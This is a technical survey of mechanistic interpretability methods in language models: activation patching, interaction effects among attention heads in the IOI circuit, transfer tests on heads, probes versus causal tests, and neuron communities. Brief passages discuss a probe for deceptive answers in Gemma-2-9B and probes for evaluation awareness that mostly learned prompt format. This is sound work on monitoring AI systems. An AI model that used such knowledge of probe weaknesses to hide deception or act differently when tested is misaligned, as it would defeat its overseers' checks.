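
| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
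| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the highest PIE of all 144 heads, but INT cancels 89% of it, and the head ranks only twelfth by NIE. It behaves much like a component of an OR gate. L9H6 is more extreme because its effect changes sign. Patching its clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference, but so does replacing that output in the clean run.

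L5H5 and L8H6 resemble components of an AND gate. They help the model use the repeated name, which the corrupted prompt lacks. Restoring either head alone therefore has almost no effect, although the clean run depends heavily on both.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe INT as inflating or deflating the NIE. This criticism is fair if a researcher reads the NIE as the head's own contribution. For a claim of necessity, however, 0.294 is the correct figure for L9H9, since the model's preference for "Mary" depends very little on this head.

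Despite its name, PIE also depends on context. It is the head's effect in one unusual state, in which a name mover's output from a sentence about Mary is patched into a run on a sentence about other people. The copy-suppression head L10H7 suppresses a name by attending to an earlier mention of it, and the corrupted prompt does not mention "Mary". This may be one reason why L9H9 has so much more effect there, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not test this explanation. PIE also varies between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation across prompt pairs was larger than its average.

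### When the interaction is small

The size of INT depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how curved the later computation is. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that:

INT = δ_M · H · δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × the greatest curvature between the four runs

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and δ_B is the change in the bypass. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the final output, averaged over the region between the four runs.

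For example, suppose the residual stream is a single number and the final output is its square. The stream is 0 in the corrupted run, and the clean prompt adds 1 through the component and 2 through the bypass. The outputs of the corrupted, denoised, noised and clean runs are then 0, 1, 4 and 9, so PIE is 1, NIE is 5 and INT is 4. The formula also gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, because the second derivative of a square is 2.

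INT is zero if changing the prompt does not affect the component or does not affect the bypass. It is also zero if the later layers add the two effects. When the prompts are similar, δ_M and δ_B tend to be small, which limits INT. Very different prompts allow a large INT but do not guarantee one.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by average NIE and by average PIE to see how much this matters in practice. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

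| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

The bound also helps explain why an earlier study of gender bias, whose prompts differed by only one pronoun, found NIE and PIE to be nearly equal and assumed no interaction.

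Most heads have little effect on a task and their order is partly arbitrary, so a low correlation can make the problem look worse than it is in practice. The correlation can be high even when INT is large, since the order would stay the same if INT halved every head's effect.

Choosing similar prompts to keep INT small can also hide part of the mechanism. A sentence with its names swapped still repeats a name, so heads that detect the repetition pass on much the same information in both runs. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, all four induction heads rank outside the top 26 by NIE. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has unrelated names.

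Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers built by Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into network weights, because they know the right circuit in advance. These models contain little interaction. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT never exceeded 0.00001 for any component or pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, so effects are mostly additive. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on these models and still fail on GPT-2.

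### Patching several components together

The effect of noising two components together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference the cross-interaction, xINT:

joint effect = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

This is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1 in the OR circuit and 1 = 1 + 1 − 1 in the AND circuit. The signs are the reverse of those for INT because INT is A's effect with the rest clean minus its effect with the rest corrupted, while xINT is A's effect with B removed minus its effect with B in place. A positive xINT therefore suggests redundancy. For example, the earlier zero-ablation figures for the name movers and backups in GPT-2 small give an xINT of 0.72 between the two groups.

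The same pattern occurs in MLP layers. GPT-2 small can complete a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing MLP1 lowers its preference for later years by 0.374, and removing MLP2 lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects.

For a larger set of components, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect is the sum of the separate NIEs plus one xINT term for every group of two or more components. Three components have four such terms, one for each pair and one for all three together. The 26-head IOI circuit has 67,108,837. Measuring NIE, PIE and INT for each head does not determine any of these terms.

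#### Removing all 144 heads

The IOI circuit provides a striking example of a negative cross-interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the circuit's heads, the other heads and all the heads together by giving them their values from the corrupted prompt:

| Heads removed | Average fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

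On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, removing every head did less damage than removing only the circuit's heads. The cross-interaction between the circuit's heads and the remaining heads was −2.52.

The method of removing the heads helps explain this. When all 144 heads take their values from the corrupted prompt, the last position receives the same information as it would on that prompt. The corrupted prompt mentions neither "Mary" nor "John", so the model should show little preference for either. When only the circuit takes corrupted values, the other 118 heads still process the real sentence and push the model towards "John". Removing them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

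Restoring the 118 heads therefore helps the answer by 1.44 logits when the circuit is in place and harms it by 1.08 when the circuit is not. Monotonicity concerns the direction of this effect, which here depends on the state of the circuit.

#### Heads whose effect changes

The same can happen to a single head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured several heads' NIE in the intact model and again after removing the three name movers:

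| Head | Role | NIE in the intact model | NIE without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L10H2 | Backup | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

Attention head L11H2 lowers the logit difference in the intact model but raises it once the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare such reversals with a study of *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in which alcohol appeared to cause infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones.

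INT measures a head's interaction with everything else at once, so it does not identify which other heads are involved. Removing the name movers barely changes the effect of L10H10, even though its clearly negative INT of −0.37 might suggest that it is redundant with them. The same removal strongly changes the effect of L10H2, whose INT is only −0.07.

The S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from "John", provide another example of this limitation. The cross-interaction is negative, as in an AND gate, for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that detects the repeated name. It is positive for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover. For example, removing L8H6 halves the harm that L10H7 does, from −1.25 to −0.62. Sorting components by comparing noising with denoising would miss this difference, because the earlier heads and the negative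 name movers all have a positive INT.

### Ranking heads by PIE

One response is to rank components by PIE, which excludes INT. On IOI, this ranking misses different heads than ranking by NIE does, and more of them. Of the 26 heads in the published circuit, 19 are in the top 26 by NIE and only 14 are in the top 26 by PIE. The NIE ranking omits the name mover L9H6 and half of the backup name movers, while the PIE ranking omits eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name and pass on its position, as well as L8H6, which has the highest NIE of any head.

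Taking every head in the top 26 of either ranking would recover 23 of the circuit's 26 heads. The other three are L11H2 and the two negative name movers, which have large negative effects, so ranking by absolute size would find them. Using both measures takes little extra compute, since denoising needs only one more patched run for each head and prompt pair. But the published circuit came partly from removing groups of heads, and the two rankings would not have shown which heads replace one another.

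### Searching for sets of components

Another response is to measure the effect of patching whole sets of components. GPT-2 small has about 3 × 10^28 sets of 26 heads, too many to test. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, use gradients to search for sets. They give each component a number between 0 (unchanged) and 1 (fully patched), adjust all the numbers together to increase the effect on a chosen score, and add a penalty that pushes each number towards 0 or 1.

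They compared this search with two simpler methods. "Top-k" takes the heads with the largest separate effects. A greedy search adds one head at a time, choosing whichever most increases the joint effect. On a gender-bias task in GPT-2 medium, the results were:

| Method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 |
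| Gradient search | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

Interactions have a moderate effect here. Heads chosen by their separate effects achieved 92% of the greedy result for the smaller set and 86% for the larger one. Top-k can outperform the gradient search. In Llama-3.2-1B, top-k scored 0.450 with 10% of heads on the same task, while the gradient search scored 0.366.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) combines a search over sets with "witnesses", later components held at their values from the starting prompt so that they cannot compensate. Without witnesses, the IOI backups had a higher NIE than the name movers (0.74 versus 0.14). With witnesses, the name movers had the higher NIE (1.16 versus 0.60). Like path patching, the version with witnesses measures contribution rather than necessity.

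Their search method, JuntaLearner, starts with large sets of heads and gradually shrinks them. They tested it on five tasks in each of three models and scored the chosen heads in three ways. "Kill" is the share of performance lost when the chosen heads are patched, "faithfulness" is the share kept when everything else is patched, and "net" is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. All three scores give extra weight to small sets.

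| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-head NIE | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With one setting per model, searching over sets of heads was hardly better than ranking heads one at a time. The larger gain in the last row is partly due to picking the best of many settings. Holding all the witnesses fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama, however, JuntaLearner was much faster than patching every head separately, taking about 15 minutes instead of 97 on the slowest task.

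These averages suggest that single-head NIE is often good enough for choosing heads that matter to a task, but they do not show that it reliably indicates what each head does or how the heads depend on one another.

### Reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend keeping INT and reporting it as a diagnostic. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that such interaction is distinct from pure mediation and can have its own clinical meaning. When INT is large, a head's measured effect may not hold in another context. The method needs a corrupted prompt, so PIE and INT are not defined under mean ablation, which inserts a value that no prompt produces.

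An INT of zero is less informative. Suppose a model has three heads and answers correctly when at least two are on. Noising one head in the clean run leaves two on, so the answer stays right, and denoising one head in the corrupted run leaves two off, so it stays wrong. NIE, PIE and INT are therefore zero for every head, yet removing any two heads makes the answer wrong. The cross-interaction of each pair is 1, which reveals the dependence.

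Averaging can also hide interactions. If two heads are redundant on half of the prompts (INT = −1) and both necessary on the other half (INT = 1), their average INT is zero. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, identify a related problem with any single signed score for a pair. Their example outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. If only two inputs are known, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Some standard scores are zero for every pair and others are plus or minus a quarter, but neither result shows that the output depends on all three inputs together. Aghilar and colleagues instead report redundancy and synergy (components doing more together than separately) as separate numbers, each taken from the context in which it is strongest. This requires many more runs. They tested all 1,024 combinations of ten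 IOI heads.

A proposed group can be checked for interactions with less computation. In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out that researchers who do not measure interactions are assuming they are zero. They suggest removing the whole group and comparing the effect with the sum of the separate effects. If the two match, the interactions are either absent or cancel out. If they differ, there is an interaction, but the comparison does not show which heads are responsible. For the IOI circuit and the remaining heads, for example, removing both has an effect of 3.68, while the separate effects sum to 6.19 (4.75 + 1.44).

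## A Qwen attention head that is readable and necessary but not transferable

The interaction effects above came from copying an activation from one prompt into a run on another. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) used the same operation to test a stronger claim, that an attention head holds the instruction "add". If it does, copying its activation into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. One head in a Qwen model looked like a good candidate because the model relied on it for questions about clock times, but copying its activation had no effect specific to addition. The activation depends on the whole prompt, which raises the problem of exogeneity.

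### How a prompt confounds an activation with an answer

Suppose a model correctly answers 100 questions about clock times. Fifty ask for the time some hours *after* a given time, which requires addition, and fifty ask for the time some hours *before* it, which requires subtraction. One head writes +1 when the question contains "after" and −1 when it contains "before", but other heads do the arithmetic, and no later component uses this head's output.

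| | Model adds when the head is at +1 | Model adds when the head is at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt sets the head | 100% | 0% |
| The researcher sets the head on all 100 prompts | 50% | 50% |

Exogeneity, the independence of a cause from how the outcome would respond to it, would make the two rows equal. If a researcher assumed exogeneity and used only the first row, Tian and Pearl's lower and upper bounds for PNS would both be 1, even without assuming monotonicity. The head would then seem to determine the operation on every prompt, although the true PNS is 0.

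Holding the prompt fixed removes the confounding. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) proves that, for a given input, the output a network would produce at a chosen internal value is independent of the value it actually takes. The proof requires any randomness in the later layers to be independent of everything before them. The paper considers a network where all information passes through that internal value, so there is no confounding across inputs either. Information can bypass a single attention head, so only the fixed-prompt result holds for a head. In a deterministic network, the head takes one value on each prompt, so the researcher has to supply a second value.

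### Information that a model does not use

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. In the clock example, a probe would identify the operation from the head's output every time. Its accuracy shows that the output contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of active features. They then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them.

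Removing features near the top of both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But removing the probe's entire direction changed 18%, so that direction captures something the model uses. Choosing features by alignment alone worked less well because it ignores how active they are. When the selection took activity into account, removing only 16 features changed 17.6% of answers.

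The confounding is easier to see in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), which examines probes meant to detect whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Devbunova trained one on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for benchmark questions and chat requests. When a language model rewrote chat requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. A new probe, trained on both kinds of prompt in both formats, mislabelled only 7.2%, so the first had mostly learned the format. The new probe may still have learned other differences, because the tests and the chat requests came from different datasets.

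A similar problem affects a study of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Quirke used. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the model 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a medical hazard. The model flagged only 45% of the hazards, but a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has knowledge it does not act on.

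However, a single doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of a case would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The probe's performance could therefore partly reflect differences in writing style rather than medical knowledge.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probing and patching at the same places in an image model trained to count objects. In the last layers, probes could read the total from the activations at a single object with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those activations did not change the model's count. In the middle layers, probes read the total poorly, yet patching could change the count, so low probe accuracy does not prove that an activation is irrelevant.

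### What a donor activation brings with it

Setting a head's activation by hand removes the confounding for the value chosen. But an activation is a long list of numbers, and researchers rarely know which of them represent "add". They usually copy the whole list from a donor prompt, and the copy also carries information about the numbers in that prompt and its wording, language and format. If the answer changes, any of these could be responsible.

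Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give a clear example in Llama 3.1 70B. They worked with *function vectors*, which are sums of the outputs of heads that help a model infer a task from examples. They built three vectors for the task of giving a word's opposite, each from prompts in a different format. Then they added each vector to a run on an English prompt that ended with "salty":

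| Format of the source prompts | Largest rise in probability |
|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56 points) |
| French, open-ended | The start of a French word for "sweet" (+31 points) |
| English, multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53 points) |

Each vector was an average over 50 prompts, which cancels details that vary between prompts but keeps what they all share, including the language and the format. A vector built from heads chosen for consistency across formats favoured "sweet" in all three cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, none of the ten most consistent heads was among the ten with the largest causal effects. The push towards French words was negligible in the smaller models.

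### Quirke's four tests

Quirke tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts covered five families of simple computation, with 25 prompts in each: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. Quirke applied four tests:

| Test | Procedure | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Set the head's output to zero at every token | The model relies on the head for these prompts |
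| Decoding | Predict the family or the operation from the head's output | The information is present |
| Repair | Zero the head, then restore its own values at either the prompt or the answer tokens | The head's output matters at those tokens |
| Transfer | Copy the head's values into a prompt that asks for a different operation | The head carries an operation that works in another prompt |

Quirke looked for heads whose removal damaged one family more than any other, and grouped the top five for each family and model into a set. This gave 18 sets, including those for a factual-recall family added as a control, and 13 of the 18 were clearly selective.

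#### The time-arithmetic head

In Qwen, removing the top five heads for clock times lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 1.875 nats, equivalent to dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop for any other family was 0.486 nats.

The highest-ranked of the five was L0H0, the first head in the first layer. When Quirke removed L0H0 alone, restoring it at prompt positions repaired 0.82 of the damage, while restoring it at answer positions repaired only 0.06. L0H0 therefore matters mainly while the model processes the question. For all five heads together, the figures were 0.72 at prompt positions and 0.48 at answer positions.

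Quirke then copied L0H0's activations at all prompt positions from an addition question (the source) into a subtraction question (the target). For example, the source might ask for the time 3 hours after 5:00 and the target for the time 3 hours before it. If L0H0 encoded addition, the copy should make the model favour 8:00 over 2:00. The log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209. Without a control, this would look like a successful transfer of addition.

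The control used a source that asked for the *same* operation as the target but differed in its surface form. No new operation could transfer in this case, yet the source's answer rose by even more:

| Heads copied | Source asks for a different operation | Source asks for the same operation |
|---|---|---|
| L0H0 | +1.209 | +1.338 |
| Top five | +1.328 | +1.600 |

The rise of 1.209 is not evidence that L0H0 carries addition, because the control shows that copying other information from the source can produce a rise at least as large. Quirke also found that the patch raised the scores of impossible and wrongly formatted answers along with the source's answer. This fits L0H0's position in the first layer, where a head receives only the tokens themselves. Its output can pass on which words and numbers appear in the question, but not the result of any earlier computation.

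The control does not rule out that the activation contains information about addition. The larger effect of everything else could hide a small effect of the operation, and the two kinds of source may differ in how much other information they carry. Quirke gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so the gap of 0.129 in the control's favour may be noise.

The failed transfer doesn't undermine the claim that the model relies on L0H0, because the evidence for that claim is the ablation. But the ablation doesn't give a probability of necessity (PN), because 1.875 nats is an average change in a score.

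#### The other heads

Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads, including L0H0, that mattered mainly at prompt positions and were also tested for transfer. None passed. Some had almost no effect on the source's answer, some lowered its score, and others moved the scores no more than the controls did.

Removing L25H12, a Mistral head for questions about dates, did 0.453 nats of damage, and restoring the head at prompt positions repaired all of it. But copying its activations from a question about the opposite relation had almost no effect. It changed the source answer's score by only 0.001 and did not change any answers.

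A likely explanation is that the head writes nearly the same output for both questions, because they share a template and the same candidate answers. Zero ablation removes all of that output, whereas copying from a matched prompt changes only the part that differs between the two prompts. The transfer test is in effect a resample ablation with a carefully chosen donor. Under this ablation, the head's PN is 0 on the prompts tested, even though zeroing the head does measurable damage.

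The evidence for decoding is weaker than the evidence for necessity. A probe on the combined outputs of the five Mistral heads chosen for dates identified the family 93% of the time. But a probe on L25H12 alone identified the operation only 56% of the time, when guessing "before" or "after" would give about 50%. For comparisons in Mistral, the figures were 91% for the five heads and 4% for the highest-ranked one. If a probe can barely identify the operation, it's not surprising that the operation fails to transfer. Quirke reports no separate accuracy for L0H0. Probes on randomly chosen heads in the same layers identified the family at least as well as probes on the selected heads.

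L28H19 in Llama had the most readable operation of any head, at 92% for properties of numbers. When Quirke copied the set of five heads that includes it, 1.3% of answers changed. But that test replaced activations only in the prompt, while L28H19 matters mainly at answer positions, so the result gives little evidence about whether this head's information could transfer.

### Could the test have detected a transfer?

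Quirke tested the method in two settings where a transferable state was known to exist, because a negative result is weak evidence if the method could not have detected such a state.

In Qwen, Quirke built a function vector for a comparison task. Adding it to a prompt that did not specify which comparison to make raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, adding the same vector left the success rate at zero. The method can supply a missing instruction, but this experiment does not show that it can override an existing one, which the transfer test requires.

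For the second control, Quirke trained a two-layer, four-head transformer three times to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit. All three models learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the operation compactly in the residual stream at the position of the instruction. In that model, the intervention raised the rate of successful overrides from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest control. The other two models had no such compact state, so they aren't evidence for or against the method.

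Neither control involved overriding an instruction in a full-sized model through an attention head's output, so Quirke does not conclude that the models lack a transferable state. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family and did not examine MLP neurons or larger groups of heads.

Quirke also looked for a transferable direction in Qwen's residual stream, using problems such as (a + b) × c. A probe easily distinguished whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. But adding the corresponding direction produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials, whether Quirke pushed towards addition or subtraction. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below 11%. One of the two pushes barely affected the output, so its result is weaker evidence against transfer.

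### Heads whose information does transfer

Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found a set of heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that are both necessary and transferable. The model had to pick an item from a list, such as the only fruit. Sharma and colleagues copied each head's *query*, the part of the computation that determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, rather than its output. When they copied queries from a "find the fruit" prompt into a "find the vehicle" prompt with a different list, the model chose the fruit from the new list. Such transfers succeeded in 86% of cases, compared with none for random heads.

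Blocking these 79 heads from reading the list cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while doing the same to 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. Every answer was right beforehand, so the group's PN on these prompts is 0.775 for this type of ablation.

Copying the query may have worked better because the query specifies what the head selects and contains little about the items in the source list. Sharma and colleagues also copied many heads together because they had found that other heads often counteracted a change to just one.

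Even this transfer depends on the form of the prompt. It worked across languages and list formats but fell almost to zero when the question came before the list. In that case, the model mostly marks matching items as it processes them and later searches for the marks. Sharma and colleagues also selected the heads by how well their queries transferred, so their result does not show how often heads found by ablation, like Quirke's, would pass the same test.

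## Groups of neurons tested together for necessity and sufficiency

Removing components one at a time can hide their combined effects, so researchers also remove whole groups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that the model uses repeatedly, then tested each group on new prompts. The best groups are both necessary and sufficient by the study's criteria. Few of the single heads in earlier sections would meet both criteria.

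### Finding neuron communities

The search does not start from a chosen behaviour. Shilov and colleagues ran the model on 10 million passages from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and examined only the last token of each:

1. They estimated how much each MLP neuron influenced the most probable next token, by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of that token's log-probability. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
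2. They linked two neurons if both made the list on the same prompts much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. They used a standard algorithm to split the linked neurons into closely connected groups, which they call *communities*. They repeated this at six levels of detail and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

They set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which made the list on more than 20% of prompts.

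### Four runs and three tests

A community can span many layers, and each test applies to a chosen set of them. Four runs of the same prompt are involved:

| Run | Community's neurons | Other MLP neurons in those layers |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Kept | Kept |
| Community removed | Set to zero | Kept |
| Only the community kept | Kept | Set to zero |
| Everything removed | Set to zero | Set to zero |

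The always-on neurons stay in place in the last two runs. Attention heads and all other layers keep working throughout, so "sufficient" means only that the community can stand in for the MLP neurons of those layers at the last token.

Shilov and colleagues compare each altered run with the intact one by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. A community passes on a prompt if it meets three conditions:

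- **Necessity:** removing the community gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** keeping only the community gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** removing everything gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

If the model had been certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 would mean the token's probability fell to about 0.50, and a divergence of 0.2 would mean it fell to 0.82.

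Without the layer test, any group of neurons would look sufficient in layers that the prediction does not depend on. The sufficiency test in *Through the Looking Glass* also excludes the 12% of one model's predictions that survive only because zeroing also removes the competing components.

### Six neurons that act after "an"

The clearest example is a community of six neurons in six layers. After the article "an", it makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the community, the top prediction is "crucial".

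Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed, 99.7% ended in "an". That figure does not show how often the model needs these neurons after "an", so Shilov and colleagues also drew 8,000 prompts ending in the article, whether or not the community had passed on them:

| Change in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
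| Remove everything except the always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's probability averaged 0.57 in the intact model. Removing six randomly chosen neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Six neurons out of 86,016 can therefore preserve most of what these layers contribute to the prediction. The exceptions are mostly stock phrases such as "to give you an", after which the model predicts "example" even without the community.

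### How much text the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues repeated the three tests on millions of new prompts. They counted a prompt as explained if at least one community passed in at least one layer.

| Requirement | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, with no more than 16 neurons | 6.7% |

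Nearly 90% of prompts therefore have no such explanation. Some of the successes may also be due to chance, since many communities and sets of layers are tested on each prompt. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between communities within each layer, leaving each community's size and layers unchanged. In a smaller experiment, the shuffled communities explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones.

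These figures are shares of prompts. The share of the model's behaviours can't be calculated because nobody has a list of them. A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities by function. It labelled 42% as completing common phrases and 20% as suppressing a particular word, but only 4% as retrieving or computing something. Grammar accounted for 3% of these communities but 15% of the prompts they explained. The unexplained prompts may depend on larger groups, on several token positions, or on small groups that the search missed.

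#### The limits of a random-neuron control

Zeroing a group of neurons can harm a model's performance far more than zeroing random neurons, even if the group carries no information about the question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for ten two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values barely differed between questions. Zeroing had therefore removed a constant signal that the model relied on, rather than information about a particular capital.

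This objection applies less to the "an" community because it passes the tests almost exclusively after "an". Replacing its values with those from prompts ending in "a" would test more directly what information it carries.

### Redundancy inside the group and outside it

Testing a group treats it as one component that is either present or absent. Removing the whole group prevents its members from compensating for one another, and the measured effect includes every interaction between them (the cross-interaction terms described earlier).

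Shilov and colleagues measured this redundancy on 100 prompts where the "an" community had passed. They removed the other neurons in the six layers, apart from the always-on ones, and tried all 64 combinations of the six members. The labels below give a neuron's layer and number:

| Members kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All but L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
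| All but L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| Only L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| Only L5:3846 and L12:14182 | About 0.2 |
| Only L14:11888 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

This group is necessary, but no single neuron in it is. L14:11888 produces most of the group's effect when it is the only member left, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

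Testing neurons as a group does not solve the problem of backups when a backup is outside the group. As with three interchangeable heads, a group with only two of three interchangeable neurons looks unnecessary because the third can take over. Keeping only that group still gives the right answer, so the group is sufficient. The IOI name movers looked unnecessary as a group for the same reason.

Two other studies found groups of neurons that were sufficient but barely necessary, or not necessary at all. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected neurons from which a probe could recognise machine-written text. Removing them from a probe that used all 9,216 neurons lowered its accuracy by no more than 0.11 percentage points for five of six text generators. The paper describes the selected neurons as one sufficient set among others. These results concern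 the probe's answers, not BERT's.

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, copying the outputs of five Gemma heads into a control question raised the log-probability of the retrieval answer by 3.33. Replacing the same outputs in the retrieval question had no measurable effect. The paper suggests that answers already almost certain leave little room for a drop. This could explain why a loss of confidence might not show. For example, if the odds of the right answer fell from 10,000 to 1 to 150 to 1, its log-probability would fall by less than 0.01, and the answer would stay right. But it doesn't explain why a necessary group would look harmless, because replacing the outputs of such a group would cause a large fall.

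For the "an" community, removing only the six neurons produced a larger median divergence than removing them together with nearly all the other neurons in their layers. This suggests that the other neurons make the prediction diverge further once the community is removed. Similarly, removing only the IOI circuit did more damage than removing all 144 heads. If the same pattern holds on individual prompts, the direction of the other neurons' effect depends on whether the community is intact.

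### The experimental tests compared with PN and PS

The necessity test uses the same two runs as PN, the intact run and the run with the community removed. PS also uses these runs, but starts from prompts that the model gets wrong without the community. If removing the community made a right answer wrong, restoring the community recreates the intact run, so the answer is right again by definition.

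The sufficiency and layer tests use the other pair of runs, one that keeps only the community and one that removes everything. Together, these runs show what the community adds when the rest of its layers is missing. This resembles PS, but for a damaged model. A community could have a high value in the damaged model and a low value in the intact one, or the reverse.

A group of neurons can also pass the tests even if removing it doesn't change the model's answer. The tests measure how closely the model reproduces its own prediction, which may already be wrong, and a divergence of 0.7 need not change the top token. To estimate PN for the "an" community, a researcher could take those of the 8,000 prompts where the model's top token is right and count how many the model gets wrong without the six neurons. Shilov and colleagues report the divergences but not this count.

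### Whether a sufficient set is unique

More than one group of neurons might pass a sufficiency test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

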